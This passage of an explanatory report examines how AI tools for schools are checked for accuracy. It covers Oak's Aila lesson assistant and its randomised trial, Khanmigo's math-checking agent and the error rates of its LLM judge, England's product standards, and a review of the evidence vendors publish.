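Experts were also supposed to approve the material. The approval procedure was complete, but according to the paper, the records don't fully show that they did. A publisher can describe an expert review in its plans without carrying it out, so a buyer should ask for dated records of the experts' decisions.

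Three learners who studied only the course's materials passed NVIDIA's exam, and 14 more were still preparing. Because the course's makers don't control the exam, these passes are good evidence that the material can work. But three people are far too few to estimate a pass rate, and they could have passed despite errors in chapters that the exam barely covered.

### Oak National Academy's lesson assistant

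Aila is a free AI lesson-planning tool from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lessons for English schools. The official record, Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* from December 2024, describes how it worked then. When a teacher requested a lesson, the software searched about 10,000 existing Oak lessons for similar ones. The teacher could choose one as a starting point. GPT-4o then wrote the new lesson section by section, and the teacher agreed to each section.

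A separate language model screened the lesson for harmful content. Oak was also developing language-model judges to assess quality across many lessons, and adjusting them to match teachers' assessments. Oak's lessons influenced the writing, but the record doesn't describe any step that compares the finished lesson with the Oak lesson it came from. Finding mistakes was therefore left mainly to the teacher.

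Oak is open about this division of work. In *Choosing AI for your school?* (Urquhart, 2026), Oak's interim head of AI quality and safety writes that accuracy is consistently teachers' top concern, and that new teachers and non-specialists might not notice an error.

Those may also be the teachers who benefit most from Aila. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports a randomised trial with teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds in 86 schools. Over ten weeks, teachers told to use Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for those told to avoid it. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources no worse than the other group's. Teachers who were new to the job or less confident in their subject benefited most.

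The quality result is reassuring, but it covers lessons that teachers had already worked on, and many teachers had adapted what Aila wrote. They also used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of Aila's unedited drafts, and the Foundation still advises teachers to check them.

### Khan Academy's tutor

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, answers students directly, so teachers can't correct its replies before students see them. Instead, people write much of the material it uses. In an interview, Toppo's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Change Schools & Change How We Test Students* (2025), Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said the tutor made fewer errors when it could refer to problems, hints and answers that people had written and verified.

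*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the system. When a student working on a maths exercise sends a message, a "math agent" checks the mathematics before the tutor replies. The agent is a language model that can run calculations in code, including with the algebra library SymPy. It used to run in every subject, but Khan Academy now runs it only in maths courses to make replies faster. The change cut the time to a full response by about 6%, but calculations in physics exercises, for example, no longer get this check.

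Khan Academy uses an LLM judge to look for wrong mathematics in the tutor's messages, including cases where the tutor accepts a student's mistake or rejects correct work. Measured against human experts, the judge misses 41% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases. If ten of 1,000 conversations contained an error, it would catch about six of them and raise about 50 false alarms. These results are similar to the second column of the batch calculation, but they are based on measured rates.

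The judge is still useful for comparing two versions of the tutor. Khan Academy adjusts its results for the judge's known error rates and tests changes on hundreds of thousands of conversations. It reports that math accuracy "held steady" when it made its math agent faster. That conclusion depends on the judge catching both versions' mistakes equally well. If the new version made subtler errors, the judge could miss more of them and rate it just as accurate.

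Khan Academy also measures whether students get the next question right without help. Giving the tutor a summary of a student's recent work improved this measure by 3.4%. The measure is based on students' answers, so it doesn't depend on an LLM judge, but it could improve even if the tutor gave a few seriously wrong explanations.

### What the rules require and what vendors show

Under England's product safety standards for AI in schools, *Generative AI* (updated in January 2026), suppliers should test new versions before release and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Products for students should offer hints first and show a complete solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. The standards also cover harmful content, privacy, security, emotional dependence and manipulation.

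They have no section on whether the teaching material is correct. They say that a product should consistently perform as intended, which presumably rules out a maths tutor that is often wrong, but they set no maximum error rate and don't ask suppliers to publish their error rates. A supplier could meet the detailed requirements on filtering and privacy and still sell worksheets with wrong answer keys.

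Buyers can't easily fill the gap from vendors' own publications. In September 2026, EdReports, an American organisation that reviews school curricula, examined the public materials of ten companies selling AI products for schools (*AI in K-12 Instructional Materials*, 2026). Only one cited third-party evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes. Two named an independent evaluator for their AI feature, one for a certificate on bias and transparency and the other for a rating of learning quality.

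EdReports chose the ten companies to represent different parts of the market and didn't test any products. Some companies may have unpublished evidence, so one in ten is a rough guide to what a buyer can find. A school should also check whether any evidence covers the AI feature itself, because some companies advertised an AI feature with research on the older product it belonged to. A trial of a reading programme from before it used AI can't show whether the passages its new feature writes are any good.

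Independent reviews may have become scarcer too. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, had rated more than 2,800 educational products for their learning potential. In January 2026 it paused those reviews to focus on the risks AI products pose to children.
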